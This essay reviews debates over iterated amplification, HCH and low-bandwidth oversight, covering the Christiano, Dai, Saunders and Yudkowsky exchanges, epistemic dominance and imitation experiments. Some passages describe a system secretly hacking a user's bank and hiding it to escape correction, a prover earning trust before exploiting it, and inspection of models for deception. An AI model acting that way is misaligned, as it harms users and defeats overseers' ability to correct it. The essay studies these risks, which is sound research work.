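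The lower figure is small enough to test. He estimated that one person generating a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would produce two million. He suspected that even a little deliberate searching would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling.

Saunders worked out roughly how much a person could see if the set of permitted inputs had either size:

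| Kind of input | Set of 10⁸ inputs | Set of 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary phrases from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

More ordinary text than arbitrary text fits within a bandwidth limit because much of it is predictable, so a low-bandwidth translator could still see many common phrases and some short sentences. For example, *Je t'aime bien* literally means "I love you well", but it is used to say "I like you", which is weaker than *Je t'aime*. H can translate it correctly without knowing why "well" weakens "love".

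Saunders points out that if the set of inputs is finite, one could record H's answer to each input and replace H with the resulting lookup table. A low-bandwidth overseer therefore can't do any task that many copies of a lookup table couldn't do together. The table may still hold tacit knowledge, as it would for *Je t'aime bien*. But it has no entry for the scene in which somebody says *Bravo*, because a scene is far too long to be an input.

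Christiano's measure also shows why safety and context pull against each other. For a subquestion to be simpler than the question it came from, Christiano requires that nobody could guess the original from it with reasonable probability. If every question has 16 subquestions, his calculation allows any one original at most a 1 in 32 chance, so each subquestion has to discard about five bits of information about where it came from. "When did this happen?" passes easily, because it could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or about the consequences of the Spanish flu. "What does *dans la glace* mean?" passes too. If the worker also learns that the phrase follows *elle s'est regardée*, the original sentence is obvious, and this is exactly the information that lets her translate it. Five bits is very little to lose from a long paragraph, but the losses add up as the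 pieces get smaller. (Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity was not the right one and expected somebody to improve on it.)

Giving each worker only a small piece of the input may also provide less protection than it seems to. In 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He gave $3,000 to the commenter eric_langlois, who argued that workers who are each safe can together carry out arbitrary computations. A malicious input might then make the whole system do something harmful, even though no worker had read anything harmful. He added, following a suggestion from Saunders, that workers who see less of the input are also less likely to notice a problem with it.

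If that is right, low-bandwidth oversight gives up some of H's knowledge for a protection that covers individuals better than the group. The alternative is to let H see more and get security from training methods that improve the distilled model's worst-case behaviour, even if the overseer is insecure. According to Saunders, Christiano thought this might be possible but considered low-bandwidth oversight the more likely solution.

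### Christiano's decision to give up the skill

Christiano took the translation example from Wei Dai and accepted most of what it implies. He proposes to "go on breaking tasks down anyway". No translator would look at a whole sentence, and translation quality would fall. After enough rounds of amplification, Christiano expects the system might know no French at all and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He calls the H in this arrangement an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

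He wanted to know whether enough copies of such an overseer could still become arbitrarily capable in other ways. He granted that they would never have the knowledge to solve some problems, including some that an individual person can solve. He thought this might be acceptable as long as the system learned to make good use of outside sources, including human experts, and stored what it found.

For low-bandwidth trees without outside sources, this amounts to accepting the third premise. The best answers such a tree can give can even be worse than H's own, since H can translate the scene and the tree cannot. Christiano is betting that general reasoning ability survives the loss of particular skills. That is reasonable for French, which an intelligent person can learn from scratch, but he doesn't show that a group of impoverished overseers would have that general ability. He gave about even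 odds that amplification, if it works well, would use an explicit core of reasoning that people understand rather than a messy one learned from humans.

Christiano had some informal evidence that work on small pieces can replace a skill people normally apply to the whole. Saunders quotes his account of a game, inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate, in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears. To defend this, the debater claims that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background, and so on down to single pixels, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify the image by following the same chain of claims in reverse.

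But the honest debater in this game has seen the whole picture and can find the ears by looking. No worker in a low-bandwidth tree sees the whole picture, so the workers would have to find the ears by going through small patches and combining their reports, without knowing which patches matter. The game suggests that explicit reasons for the right answer exist and that a judge can check them, but it doesn't show how a tree would find those reasons or how much work that would take. Three rounds are also not much evidence about image classification in general. Saunders thought that searching over possible solutions might restore performance, though by a process quite unlike human reasoning.

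### Whether the system could still compete

Losing the ability to translate French matters more if competing systems keep it. In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, Dai argues that people will expect a safe version of a technique to keep up with minor variations of it. Iterated amplification with larger pieces is one such variation, and it would translate better. He concludes that the scheme can at best be aligned, if the pieces are small enough, or match the best available performance, if they are larger, but not both. He quotes Ajeya Cotra's description of the scheme, which expressed the hope that it would do both.

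Christiano replied that he was trying to match only reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward, including methods like AlphaZero's. In his view, copying human expertise is a different problem, as is handing a task to a human, and such problems may not all have clean solutions. People are a useful but possibly harmful source of data, and one has to deal with that danger whether the system learns from them or only consults them.

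This reply is consistent with his earlier claim, since he gave the same target when he announced the prize. If trial and error alone could produce a good translator, the scheme would have to produce one too. Dai's example shows only that a person's existing skill is lost when the task is split into small pieces, not that the scheme couldn't produce a good translator.

But the reply also makes the scheme less useful. Someone choosing between two AI systems will compare what they can do, however each learned to do it. Christiano concentrated on reinforcement learning partly because he thought it the most likely form for powerful AI in the short term. Today's leading systems are language models, which learn first from enormous amounts of human writing and then by reinforcement learning, so much of what they can do comes from the kind of learning he had set aside as a separate problem.

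### Understanding what someone is asking for

Unlike translating French, understanding requests is a skill that a system needs to be useful. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai argues that people cannot break this skill down either. Before H can break a task down, H has to work out what the person wants, which resembles translating the request into a set of smaller tasks. If H sees only small pieces of the request, H may never get to use what H knows about how people talk and what they usually mean.

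Dai gives the example of ambiguity. Someone with a shallow understanding of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence could mean two things, so they never think to ask which one the speaker meant. A low-bandwidth overseer would take requests too literally without realising it.

Dai applies the same reasoning to corrigibility, which he uses roughly to mean being helpful to users and keeping them in control. When he tries to be corrigible, he forms a picture of the user from everything he knows about that person and about people in general. He weighs the request against the user's values and looks for a course of action that leaves the user in control. He cannot fully explain how he does any of this. If H can't either, splitting the work into subquestions could lose some of H's competence and some of what was supposed to make the system safe.

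In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai imagines asking an AI system to make him some money. The system hacks into his bank undetectably because it doesn't know that this is against his morals. Christiano considers this a mistake in competence that is fairly easy to avoid. He would call the system incorrigible if it had hidden the hack to escape correction. He thinks an aligned system can still make mistakes, even ones a thoughtful human would not make.

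This distinction answers the charge that a poor understanding of people must turn a system against them, but it doesn't show that such a system would be safe to use. Dai points out that a system much worse than a person at modelling its user must either refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant would. Christiano doubted that it would necessarily be much more dangerous, since modelling the user is only one of many things that affect the risk. He also expected that by the time the system reached human level, its ability to model people would depend mostly on the trained model's capacity, and less on the early rounds of amplification. But under perfect imitation the model's answers can be no better than the tree's, so the later, more heavily amplified trees would have to understand people better, and that improvement would need a source.

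Christiano agreed that a small core of reasoning cannot reliably detect ambiguities. He hoped to find a core that starts out poor at this and improves through amplification, without ever working against the user. He called Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess at how amplification could work.

Dai also questions why early versions of the system should learn about people from outside sources, since they would contribute little except the ability to carry out literal instructions, and one could apply machine learning to the same sources directly. The system might also corrupt the outside people it consults if it shows them large pieces of a problem, and it would miss part of what they know if it shows them small ones. This worry applies mainly to people who answer the system's questions. The system cannot corrupt a book that already exists, although a low-bandwidth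 overseer would still have to read it a few words at a time. Christiano had already acknowledged that using outside information involves a trade-off between benefits and risks, and claimed only to have separated that problem from the training of the system.

### Training people to work on small pieces

Careful preparation might recover some of the skill that is lost when a task is split into pieces. In the same discussion, Saunders argues that it's unfair to ask whether someone with 15 minutes would spot an ambiguity, because a community of AI researchers could spend a long time on the problem beforehand and train a person who, with many assistants, would spot it. He thought this was difficult and might fail, and wanted to test it with experiments like Ought's.

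Dai replied that this kind of training amounts to writing an algorithm and having people execute it as "human transistors", so researchers who can write such an algorithm might as well run it on a computer. Christiano saw two advantages to keeping amplification. He considered speed the more important one, because the algorithm might work but be exponentially slow, and repeated distillation could make it fast enough to compete. The other was that even people restricted to small inputs can express much more than anyone could write as code.

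A faster algorithm still contains only what somebody managed to put into it, so speed does not help preserve tacit knowledge. People's greater expressive power does preserve some of it, because H can respond to a short phrase in ways that no programmer could spell out. This helps only to the extent that the task can be broken into short phrases. In his essay, Saunders concludes that low-bandwidth amplification is not really a way for AI to learn to reason from humans. Humans would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would then learn from that reasoning.

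In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano had already listed obstacles that he thought might make the approach fail completely. One was that some parts of human thinking might be both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to break down safely. He gave the largest award, $5,000, to Dai's post and the discussion around it, and $2,000 to Saunders for explaining the low-bandwidth constraint clearly.

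Saunders was unsure whether any size between ten words and a full day with the whole file would let people see enough to be competent while keeping them safe from attack. The answer may well differ from skill to skill, since *glace* needs only its sentence and *Bravo* may need several pages. Saunders also points out that people who cannot break tasks down well with large pieces will certainly fail with small ones. Experiments can therefore begin with large pieces, before anyone knows how small the pieces must be to keep attacks out.

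## Insights that no person in the tree has

H knows French, though a tree of people working on small pieces may lose that knowledge. Knowledge that H never had is a different test of the third premise, that human steps and messages cannot produce some intuitions. Showing H more of the task doesn't supply this knowledge. The tree would have to reach the insight by reasoning, or find it in some other system and come to understand it.

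### Ramanujan and the house numbers

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan left nearly 3,900 results, many of them entirely new, and other mathematicians have since proved nearly all correct. He is famous for reaching them in sudden flashes he couldn't explain. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), the forum writer zhukeepa uses him as a test case for HCH.

In one well-known story, a friend named Mahalanobis gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street whose houses are numbered 1 to n. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. The puzzle was to find n and x, given that the street has between 50 and 500 houses. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said that as soon as he heard the problem he knew the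 answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

School algebra is enough to check most of this. The numbers to the left of x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to the right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. If the two are equal, then x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 turns this into

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1,

which is a case of Pell's equation, p² − 2q² = 1, with p = 2n + 1 and q = 2x. Its solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2:

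√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))).

Cutting this off later and later gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on, and every second fraction from 3/2 onwards solves the equation. For example, 17/12 gives a street of 8 houses with x = 6, where 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 7 + 8. The only solution in the range Mahalanobis asked for comes from 577/408, which gives n = 288 and x = 204.

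Once somebody suggests the continued fraction for √2, a tree of people can do the rest. zhukeepa agrees that explicit reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but sees no reason to expect it to reproduce the intuitions behind them. As far as zhukeepa knows, no mathematician since has reasoned in Ramanujan's style, although thousands have been able to read his work.

If H were Ramanujan, his intuition would be available within a single step, like the doctor's. zhukeepa therefore asks whether HCH could come to know everything known by an AI theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did, if no one in the tree reasons that way.

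### Epistemic dominance and ascription universality

Christiano tries to make this question precise in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He admits he has no idea how to define knowledge, so he tries to say when one system is better informed than another in terms of their beliefs.

HCH's beliefs are the answers it gives to questions. For any other computation C, somebody has to infer beliefs from what C does. One could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth, or assume that it is trying to look human and infer what it believes about human players. Christiano allows every reasonable method of inference, as long as the method doesn't do the hard work itself. A program that answers "yes" to every question is right about Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would be unreasonable to say it knows the theorem.

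It would be natural to call HCH better informed than C if its estimate of every quantity were more accurate. But no system can meet that standard, because even learning a true fact will move some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano's definition relies on an observer, whose own expectations are E. Let E₁ be HCH's expectations and E₂ the ones ascribed to C. Then E₁ dominates E₂ if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

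for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations. So whatever the observer finds out about what HCH and C believe, the observer's best guess at X is whatever the observer expects HCH's guess to be.

Suppose the observer learns that HCH gives some identity a 90 per cent chance of being true and that the prover gives it 20 per cent. If HCH dominates the prover, the observer also settles on 90 per cent. If the prover's estimate would instead lower the observer's to 60 per cent, the prover apparently has information that HCH lacks, and HCH does not dominate it.

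HCH epistemically dominates a computation C if, for every reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to C, HCH dominates the beliefs ascribed. No fixed system can epistemically dominate all computations, because some computation is always more sophisticated than the system. Christiano therefore considers a family of systems, with a member A[C] for each computation C, and calls the family ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. He is mainly interested in families where A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C.

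For HCH, he assumes that a tree with budget kN, where k is a constant, epistemically dominates any computation that HCH could simulate with budget N. Suppose k is 10 and a million calls to human workers would be enough to run the prover by hand. Under this assumption, a tree with a budget of ten million calls would know everything the prover knows.

This is much stronger than being able to run the prover, which HCH can do with any prover if its budget is large enough. Christiano hoped for it mainly in versions of HCH with extra help. In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, one of his aims is for HCH with advice and budget kn to dominate HCH with budget n and no advice. The advice is the text of a certain length that HCH would rate as most informative about the question, and finding it takes an enormous search. Pure imitative amplification trains M to match a tree without this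 advice. Christiano also describes more practical versions, including one where HCH uses tools for inspecting a neural network's internals, but he thinks none of them is plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

A universal system must also know whatever the observer knows. Christiano notes that a tree whose workers see only small inputs therefore fails the definition from an ordinary person's point of view, because it has lost the know-how that people can use only on larger inputs. A French speaker, for example, would not defer to it about sarcasm. Christiano suggests judging such a tree from a similarly impoverished point of view, but concedes that this risks assuming that the impoverished view is good enough, which is what is in question.

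### Learning to trust a method without an explanation

Christiano's argument for dominance relies on a method's track record. He imagines a computation C that searches through programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a large set of past questions, and then uses f on new ones. HCH has access to the same past questions.

If f works by deduction from axioms, HCH can match it fairly easily. One of Christiano's examples of an axiom is that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. HCH can follow f's deductions and check how well the axioms account for the known answers. Suppose HCH initially gives an axiom a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, then finds 20 independent observations that are each twice as likely if the axiom is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds are now about 1,050 to 1 in favour of the axiom. HCH can adopt it and draw the same conclusions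 as f.

Christiano then describes a more alien f, which forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It finds the large table of numbers that maximises the log determinant under certain constraints, then reads its forecast from one cell. Each row stands for some event, and the cell where rows i and j meet is meant to be the probability that both events happen, but the program doesn't label the events. HCH can easily learn that the forecasts are good. But the other cells may hold much information about the world, and HCH doesn't dominate C until it can interpret them.

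To do that, it has to search for an interpretation of the rows. If events 1 and 2 together guarantee event 3, the probability of 1 and 2 cannot be higher than the probability of 1 and 3, so the table has to satisfy that inequality. An interpretation that explains hundreds of otherwise unexplained constraints through familiar facts like this one, and also explains why the forecasts are accurate, is unlikely to do so by chance. Christiano hopes that finding such an interpretation would not be much harder than finding f was. He calls the whole discussion "pretty speculative".

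HCH could take the same approach to the Ramanujan-like prover. If nearly all of the prover's past identities had turned out to be true, HCH would have good reason to believe the next one before anyone proved it. HCH would then have the prover's conclusions, though not necessarily its sense of where to look for new ones. A good record can also be misleading, because a prover with aims of its own might state only truths until people trusted it and then exploit that trust. To dominate such a prover, HCH would have to know about the plan.

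### How much understanding could cost

In a comment on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Dai guesses that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover to learn how and why it succeeds, then reproduce the same kind of reasoning. He finds this plausible but doesn't see why it should take only a constant factor more computation than running the prover. HCH might have to untangle convoluted algorithms and develop new theory. For a prover like Ramanujan, it might first need a good theory of logical uncertainty, that is, of how confident to be in mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Then it would have to notice that the prover uses an approximation to that theory to guide its search. Dai thinks the computation required could easily grow faster than N, and perhaps faster than any fixed power of N.

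The difference is large even in a mild case. If running the prover takes a million worker calls of 15 minutes each and k is 10, understanding it takes about 285 years of continuous human work, which a large group could do in a few months. If the work instead grows as N², understanding the prover takes about 28.5 million years.

Christiano grants part of this. He writes that an argument for why f works may be much harder to find than f, and far longer than f once it is in a form that people can follow. He relies on the track record because it avoids the need for such an argument. His way of counting also helps somewhat, because in his examples C includes the search that found f, so N covers the compute used for training as well as for running the finished program. If training took a million times as much compute as a single run, HCH has at least a million runs' worth of compute for understanding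 the program. That may still be too little if Dai is right about the theory HCH would need, and neither of them offers a proof.

Dai also wonders what machine learning would contribute if the overseer did understand everything. Training a network would then amount to the overseer programming it by hand, through small adjustments from a random starting point, and ordinary programming would probably be more efficient. He concludes that the scheme may have less to do with machine learning than it appears to, or that it needs some way to be safe without complete understanding.

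Another commenter proposes asking less of filtered-HCH, Christiano's design for a tree that checks its own work. Filtered-HCH looks for the best argument that some reasoning contains something harmful, judges that argument, and withholds the answer if it finds the argument convincing. It runs this check three times and follows the majority result. Suppose a computation has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, and a check uses ten times as much compute and is therefore ten times as likely to go wrong. If the checks fail independently, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in 10 billion. But if understanding the computation takes a million times as much compute as running it, this estimate gives no reason to trust the check.

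As a fallback, the commenter would treat any computation as problematic if the tree can't understand it in kN steps. The checks would then take little computation, whatever the prover is like. But it also means giving up the claim that HCH knows everything the prover knows, and the commenter doubts that Christiano was arguing for it.

In a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes what people would give up by following such a rule. In his example, an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. Refusing, he says, means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

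The fallback rule does less harm in mathematics than in most other fields. If the tree can prove an identity for itself, it doesn't matter how the prover came up with it, so the rule excludes only the identities too hard to prove within the budget. An accelerator design, or a verdict that a patient is seriously ill, comes with no such proof. A tree that follows the rule would reject many good answers of this kind, and a model that imitates the tree perfectly would do the same.

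### How alien was Ramanujan?

The anecdotes may exaggerate how strange Ramanujan's thinking was. One commenter on zhukeepa's post argues that an experienced mathematician could see within a minute that the house puzzle reduces to Pell's equation. From there, continued fractions are a standard association that takes a fraction of a second to make, and they were a major theme of Ramanujan's work. Ramanujan also reported visions of scrolls covered in mathematics, but according to the commenter, the biography that describes them doesn't claim that the scrolls' contents were new, correct, or the source of his results.

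The same goes for the best-known story about him. When his colleague G. H. Hardy said his taxi had the dull number 1729, Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). The mathematician Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan filled before going to Cambridge, says one of those notebooks already contained the fact about 1729. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step and that nothing simply "came to" him.

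The commenter, who admits to not having read much about Ramanujan, concludes that anyone able to imitate today's best mathematicians could imitate him too. That is reassuring if H is one of those mathematicians, who can recognise Pell's equation within a single step, but less so if H is an ordinary person. The recognition takes a minute, but only after hundreds or thousands of hours of work on similar problems, and a tree of ordinary people would have to get the benefit of those hours some other way. An AI prover might also have learned from practice of a kind no mathematician has had, so it could be very alien even if Ramanujan was not.

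### A learned rule that H cannot apply

M also gets plenty of practice, and H may have trouble using what M learns from it. Dai raised this problem in the comments on *Prize for probable problems*. He expected that reinforcement learning would eventually be able to solve problems for which people need creative insight. It seemed to him that H could keep up only by understanding H's own creative search well enough to break it into subquestions, and people don't have that kind of access to their own minds.

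Christiano answered that if reinforcement learning can produce creative behaviour, amplification can too. The tree searches a small part of the space of possible answers, M learns to predict the results quickly, and H uses the improved M to search further, much as AlphaZero does in board games. He thinks the hard part is doing this without introducing a search that works against the user. Saunders added that the search should start with small problems, so that what M learns from them makes larger ones feasible.

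Dai tested this with the task of finding, for a given input t, a string s of binary digits, or bits, that passes some fixed test. Suppose the strings are 10 bits long, so there are 1,024 of them. M has learned that the first bit of s almost always equals the parity of t, which is 0 if t contains an even number of 1s and 1 if it contains an odd number. M therefore has to try only 512 strings in most cases.

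The next round has strings of 11 bits. H splits the problem in the obvious way, asking one copy of M for a solution that starts with 0 and another for a solution that starts with 1. Each copy then has ten bits left to find, or 1,024 possible strings. The rule can't help either copy, because it concerns only the first bit, which H has already fixed. H could have used the rule to choose which of the two searches to run, but H doesn't know it exists. The rule is in M's weights, and nobody has asked M a question that would reveal it.

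Saunders suggested that before starting either search, H ask M how likely each one is to find a solution, then run the more promising one first. M only needs to have learned from earlier searches which branches tend to succeed, even if it can't state the rule.

| Problem | Strings to search |
|---|---|
| 10 bits, no rule | 1,024 |
| 10 bits, M applies the rule and it holds | 512 |
| 11 bits, H splits on the first bit and runs both searches | 2,048 |
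| 11 bits, H first asks which branch is likelier and M is right | 1,024 |

If the rule holds 95 per cent of the time, exactly one branch contains a solution, and H finishes one branch before starting the other, the average is about 1,075 strings. Choosing the first branch at random would give an average of 1,536. The worst case is still 2,048, and Saunders claimed an improvement only in the average.

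With an unlimited budget, H finds the solution either way, and the rule affects only speed. But if the budget allows only 1,100 strings, H can complete just one of the two searches. It then finds the solution about 95 per cent of the time with Saunders's question and about half the time without it. So on a fixed budget, knowledge that nobody in the tree can state may determine whether the tree gets the right answer.

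Dai objected that Saunders's question works because H already knows what kind of rule to expect. M might instead have learned, for example, to run an algorithm G on t to produce a list of complete guesses and then check them in order. Five good guesses could replace a search of 1,024 strings. Asking which half of the strings looks more promising would save only part of that work, and H wouldn't know to ask for the list.

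Saunders thought it might be enough to recover some of the rules. A small set of general questions, most of them variations on how likely a partial solution is to lead to a complete one, might capture enough of what M knows to make each round of search practical. He compared this with the Go program AlphaGo, whose first network learned to predict experts' moves. It didn't learn everything the experts knew, but it learned enough to guide a search that did better. M might also be able to apply G directly to longer strings, though networks of the time were not good at generalising in this way. Saunders accepted that, at some levels of ability, an ordinary system might be able to solve a problem that one trained by amplification could not.

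He was not sure that any of this resolved the difficulty, and he asked for a concrete example in which rules from small problems don't carry over to large ones. It had to be a problem people can solve. Finding a string that a cryptographic function turns into a given output would not count, because people can't do that and such functions are designed to leave no useful patterns.

### Many people with one day each

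If each worker in the tree has one eight-hour day, no worker understands more than H could after one day of study. A mathematician who practises for 10,000 hours spends 1,250 such days on it and begins each day with what she learned on the earlier ones. In a tree, 1,250 workers put in the same number of hours, but every one of them starts as the same H. They have notes from the workers before them, though a person who reads 250 words a minute for the full eight hours gets through 120,000 words and has no time left to use them.

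Eliezer Yudkowsky bases an objection on this in an exchange with Christiano that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in 2018. He imagines people who know only arithmetic in the morning but are bright enough to understand algebra by the evening, when their time runs out. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using information about how the slope of the loss changes, without writing out the full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian. For a network with a million weights, that table would have a trillion entries.

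Yudkowsky chose the example of Hessian-free optimisation because it has no simple everyday analogy. One can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but he knows of no similar picture that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design. He also thinks someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with one. The workers could execute a program that makes the discovery for them, as an unlimited HCH can, but Yudkowsky rules that out because they would then be like an "immortal dog" trained to operate a Turing machine. Their good intentions would have no influence over a project none of them understood.

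The one-day limit comes from the need for training data. As Yudkowsky understands the scheme, M needs many examples of what H does, and nobody could collect enough of them if each took a month. He would worry less about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano.

Other tasks suit short-lived workers much better. Suppose somebody is choosing where to buy a house, with 200 possible cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each city, and 20 features to check in each neighbourhood. At an hour per check and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need 60 years. In a tree, a separate copy of that person can do each of the 120,000 checks. Other copies can combine the reports on each neighbourhood, then compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one is left after 13 rounds. The copy who looks into schools in one place doesn't need to know anything about the parks in another.

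Drafting a legal contract is less like this. Some supporters of HCH hope that, say, 2¹⁰⁰ copies of a business owner could draft one as well as an owner who is already an expert. For the scheme to work, the tree only has to do as well as the expert would, not resemble one person thinking for a very long time. The copies can divide up the statutes and look for loopholes clause by clause, but somebody has to see which clauses matter and how they affect one another, and lawyers spend years learning to do that.

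Human organisations often outperform their members, but *New report*, an outline of the paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives reasons to think that human groups gain puzzlingly little problem-solving power as they grow. One example is the chess match that Garry Kasparov won against "the World", a large online team that voted on its moves. The vote is a poor model of HCH, however, because most voters were much weaker players than Kasparov and did not work through a tree of subquestions.

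Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He doesn't think this is a strong objection, because he expects people, even those with only a short time each, to "eventually converge to good enough answers". Yudkowsky doubts that they would. He gives the example of a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat the longer it runs, up to a point. Training a second network to predict the first one's state after 100 steps, and then running the first from there, saves time but doesn't raise the level at which its play stops improving. The network gets no feedback on whether it is winning. He says amplification works only if the thing being amplified could become very smart in the limit.

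Yudkowsky and Christiano both accept that the limit depends on H. They disagree about whether an H who works for a day at a time is already above the threshold for open-ended progress, and Christiano describes this as a disagreement about how far people can break cognitive work into parts. Choosing a better H would help in some cases. If H has spent years studying mathematics, a day is enough time to use calculus, and Yudkowsky's example is much weaker. A similar example would then need a subject that takes years to learn and that nobody has learned yet.

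M is the only part of the scheme that learns over a long period. It trains on the work of many separate days and may develop something like an expert's intuition for a subject, but the workers can use this only through M's answers to their questions. The string search is a small example of the same problem.

Christiano proposed settling the matter by experiment, using simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. He ruled out testing Hessian-free optimisation, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, but thought he could test things that looked harder to him. The experiment would have to prevent the workers from completing the tasks by mechanically executing a program.

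## Whether a trained model can surpass the answers it imitates

The 2018 amplification experiments could not settle the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because they replaced H with a program that already contained a complete method for every task. They do show how closely a real model follows its target. No training run reaches zero loss, so every real model differs from its target somewhere. If some of those differences are improvements, the limit imposed by imitation may matter less in practice than in theory.

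### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues trained models on five tasks. One was the sum over strings of binary digits described earlier. In the others, the model had to find the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables, the shortest route between two points in a network, the label of a group of connected points, or the result of applying a permutation many times.

A permutation is like a game in which 64 people pass a parcel. Each person always hands it to the same person, and no two people hand it to the same one. The question is who holds the parcel after a given number of passes, up to 63. For 13 passes, H asks M who will have it after six, then who will have it six passes after that, and looks up the last pass directly. H sees only the questions, the replies and the few facts it looks up, while M reads the whole table of who passes to whom.

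For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It used about twice as much computation per question, because each training answer took between three and ten calls to M and to the second model that predicted H's choices. But it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, depending on the task, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

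In these experiments, M was always less accurate than its target, Amp(M), because it had not yet learned to copy it perfectly. Errors also built up as questions got longer. Suppose M answers about 98 per cent of six-pass questions correctly. H needs two correct replies to answer a 13-pass question and gets both about 96 per cent of the time, so M learns the longer questions from a target that is wrong more often.

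To find the shortest route, H does something closer to a search. H asks M for a first step from x towards y, and sometimes compares it with a random neighbour of x by asking M how far each is from y. H then returns the closer one, and M learns to give that answer. Over many rounds, M finds routes that no single call to H would have found, though a patient person could find them by checking every path.

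These experiments don't test whether M can surpass HCH, because the program splits every question correctly, so HCH answers every question correctly and M has no better answer to find. A test would need a task where the experimenters know the right answer but HCH can't reach it, and would check whether M gives that answer anyway. Christiano and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether people can break down interesting real tasks. They also say that solving the pieces of a problem separately is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole, which is one reason M might abandon H's method.

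### Four ways to differ from a target

A model may be faster than its target, make fewer random errors, bring knowledge from earlier training, or store knowledge that its answers don't show. Further imitation training affects these differences in different ways:

| Difference from the target | What more imitation training does | Better answers at zero loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Keeps it, because the loss measures only answers | No |
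| Fewer random errors | Keeps it, if the model always gives its most likely answer | Yes, but a larger tree could give them too |
| Knowledge from earlier training | Removes its effect wherever it contradicts the target | No |
| Knowledge that answers don't show | Keeps it where it helps to predict the target | No |

Speed is the simplest case, since further imitation does not slow the model down. Speed can improve answers indirectly, because H can do more in 15 minutes if each call to M replaces more work. But HCH could give the same answers with a larger budget.

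Hubinger made his remark about compression in a discussion of oversight. In the scheme he examines, Amp(M) inspects M for signs of deception each time the target changes, so the inspector is at least as strong as anything M has learned to imitate. M could still become stronger than the inspector by compressing its targets, but Hubinger doesn't say in what way it would be stronger.

A model that finds a shorter method than H's might gain only speed, but the shorter method can also give different answers. Suppose H makes a random error in one of every hundred additions. The shortest rule that fits nearly all the data is correct addition, and a model that learns it will be more accurate than H. If H instead always takes 5 + 9 to be 13, the model needs only one exception to its rule to match H, and with enough examples it will learn that exception. Learning a shorter method therefore improves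 on the answers being imitated mainly when their mistakes have no pattern, or when there is too little data to reveal one.

### Averaging out random errors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that imitation alone doesn't remove even random errors. Suppose k experts, f₁ to fₖ, each answer an equal share of the training questions. A model f that minimises the loss learns the average of their answer probabilities, so its expected score R is the average of their scores:

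R(f) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) / k.

An average can't be higher than its largest member, so the model does no better than the best expert.

A model can surpass the answers it imitates if it stops drawing its own answers at random from the probabilities it has learned. When a language model's temperature setting is near zero, it always gives the answer with the highest probability. Suppose three chess players each find the best move in some position 40 per cent of the time and otherwise make a blunder, always the same one for each player but different from the others'. A model trained to imitate all three gives the best move a probability of 40 per cent and each blunder 20 per cent. If it draws at random, it plays no better than they do. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the best move, because that is the move the three choose most often overall.

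To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the written records of games from the chess website Lichess. The first network's training data included only games between players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. The networks received no reward for winning. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their data, but the third did not surpass the players in its data.

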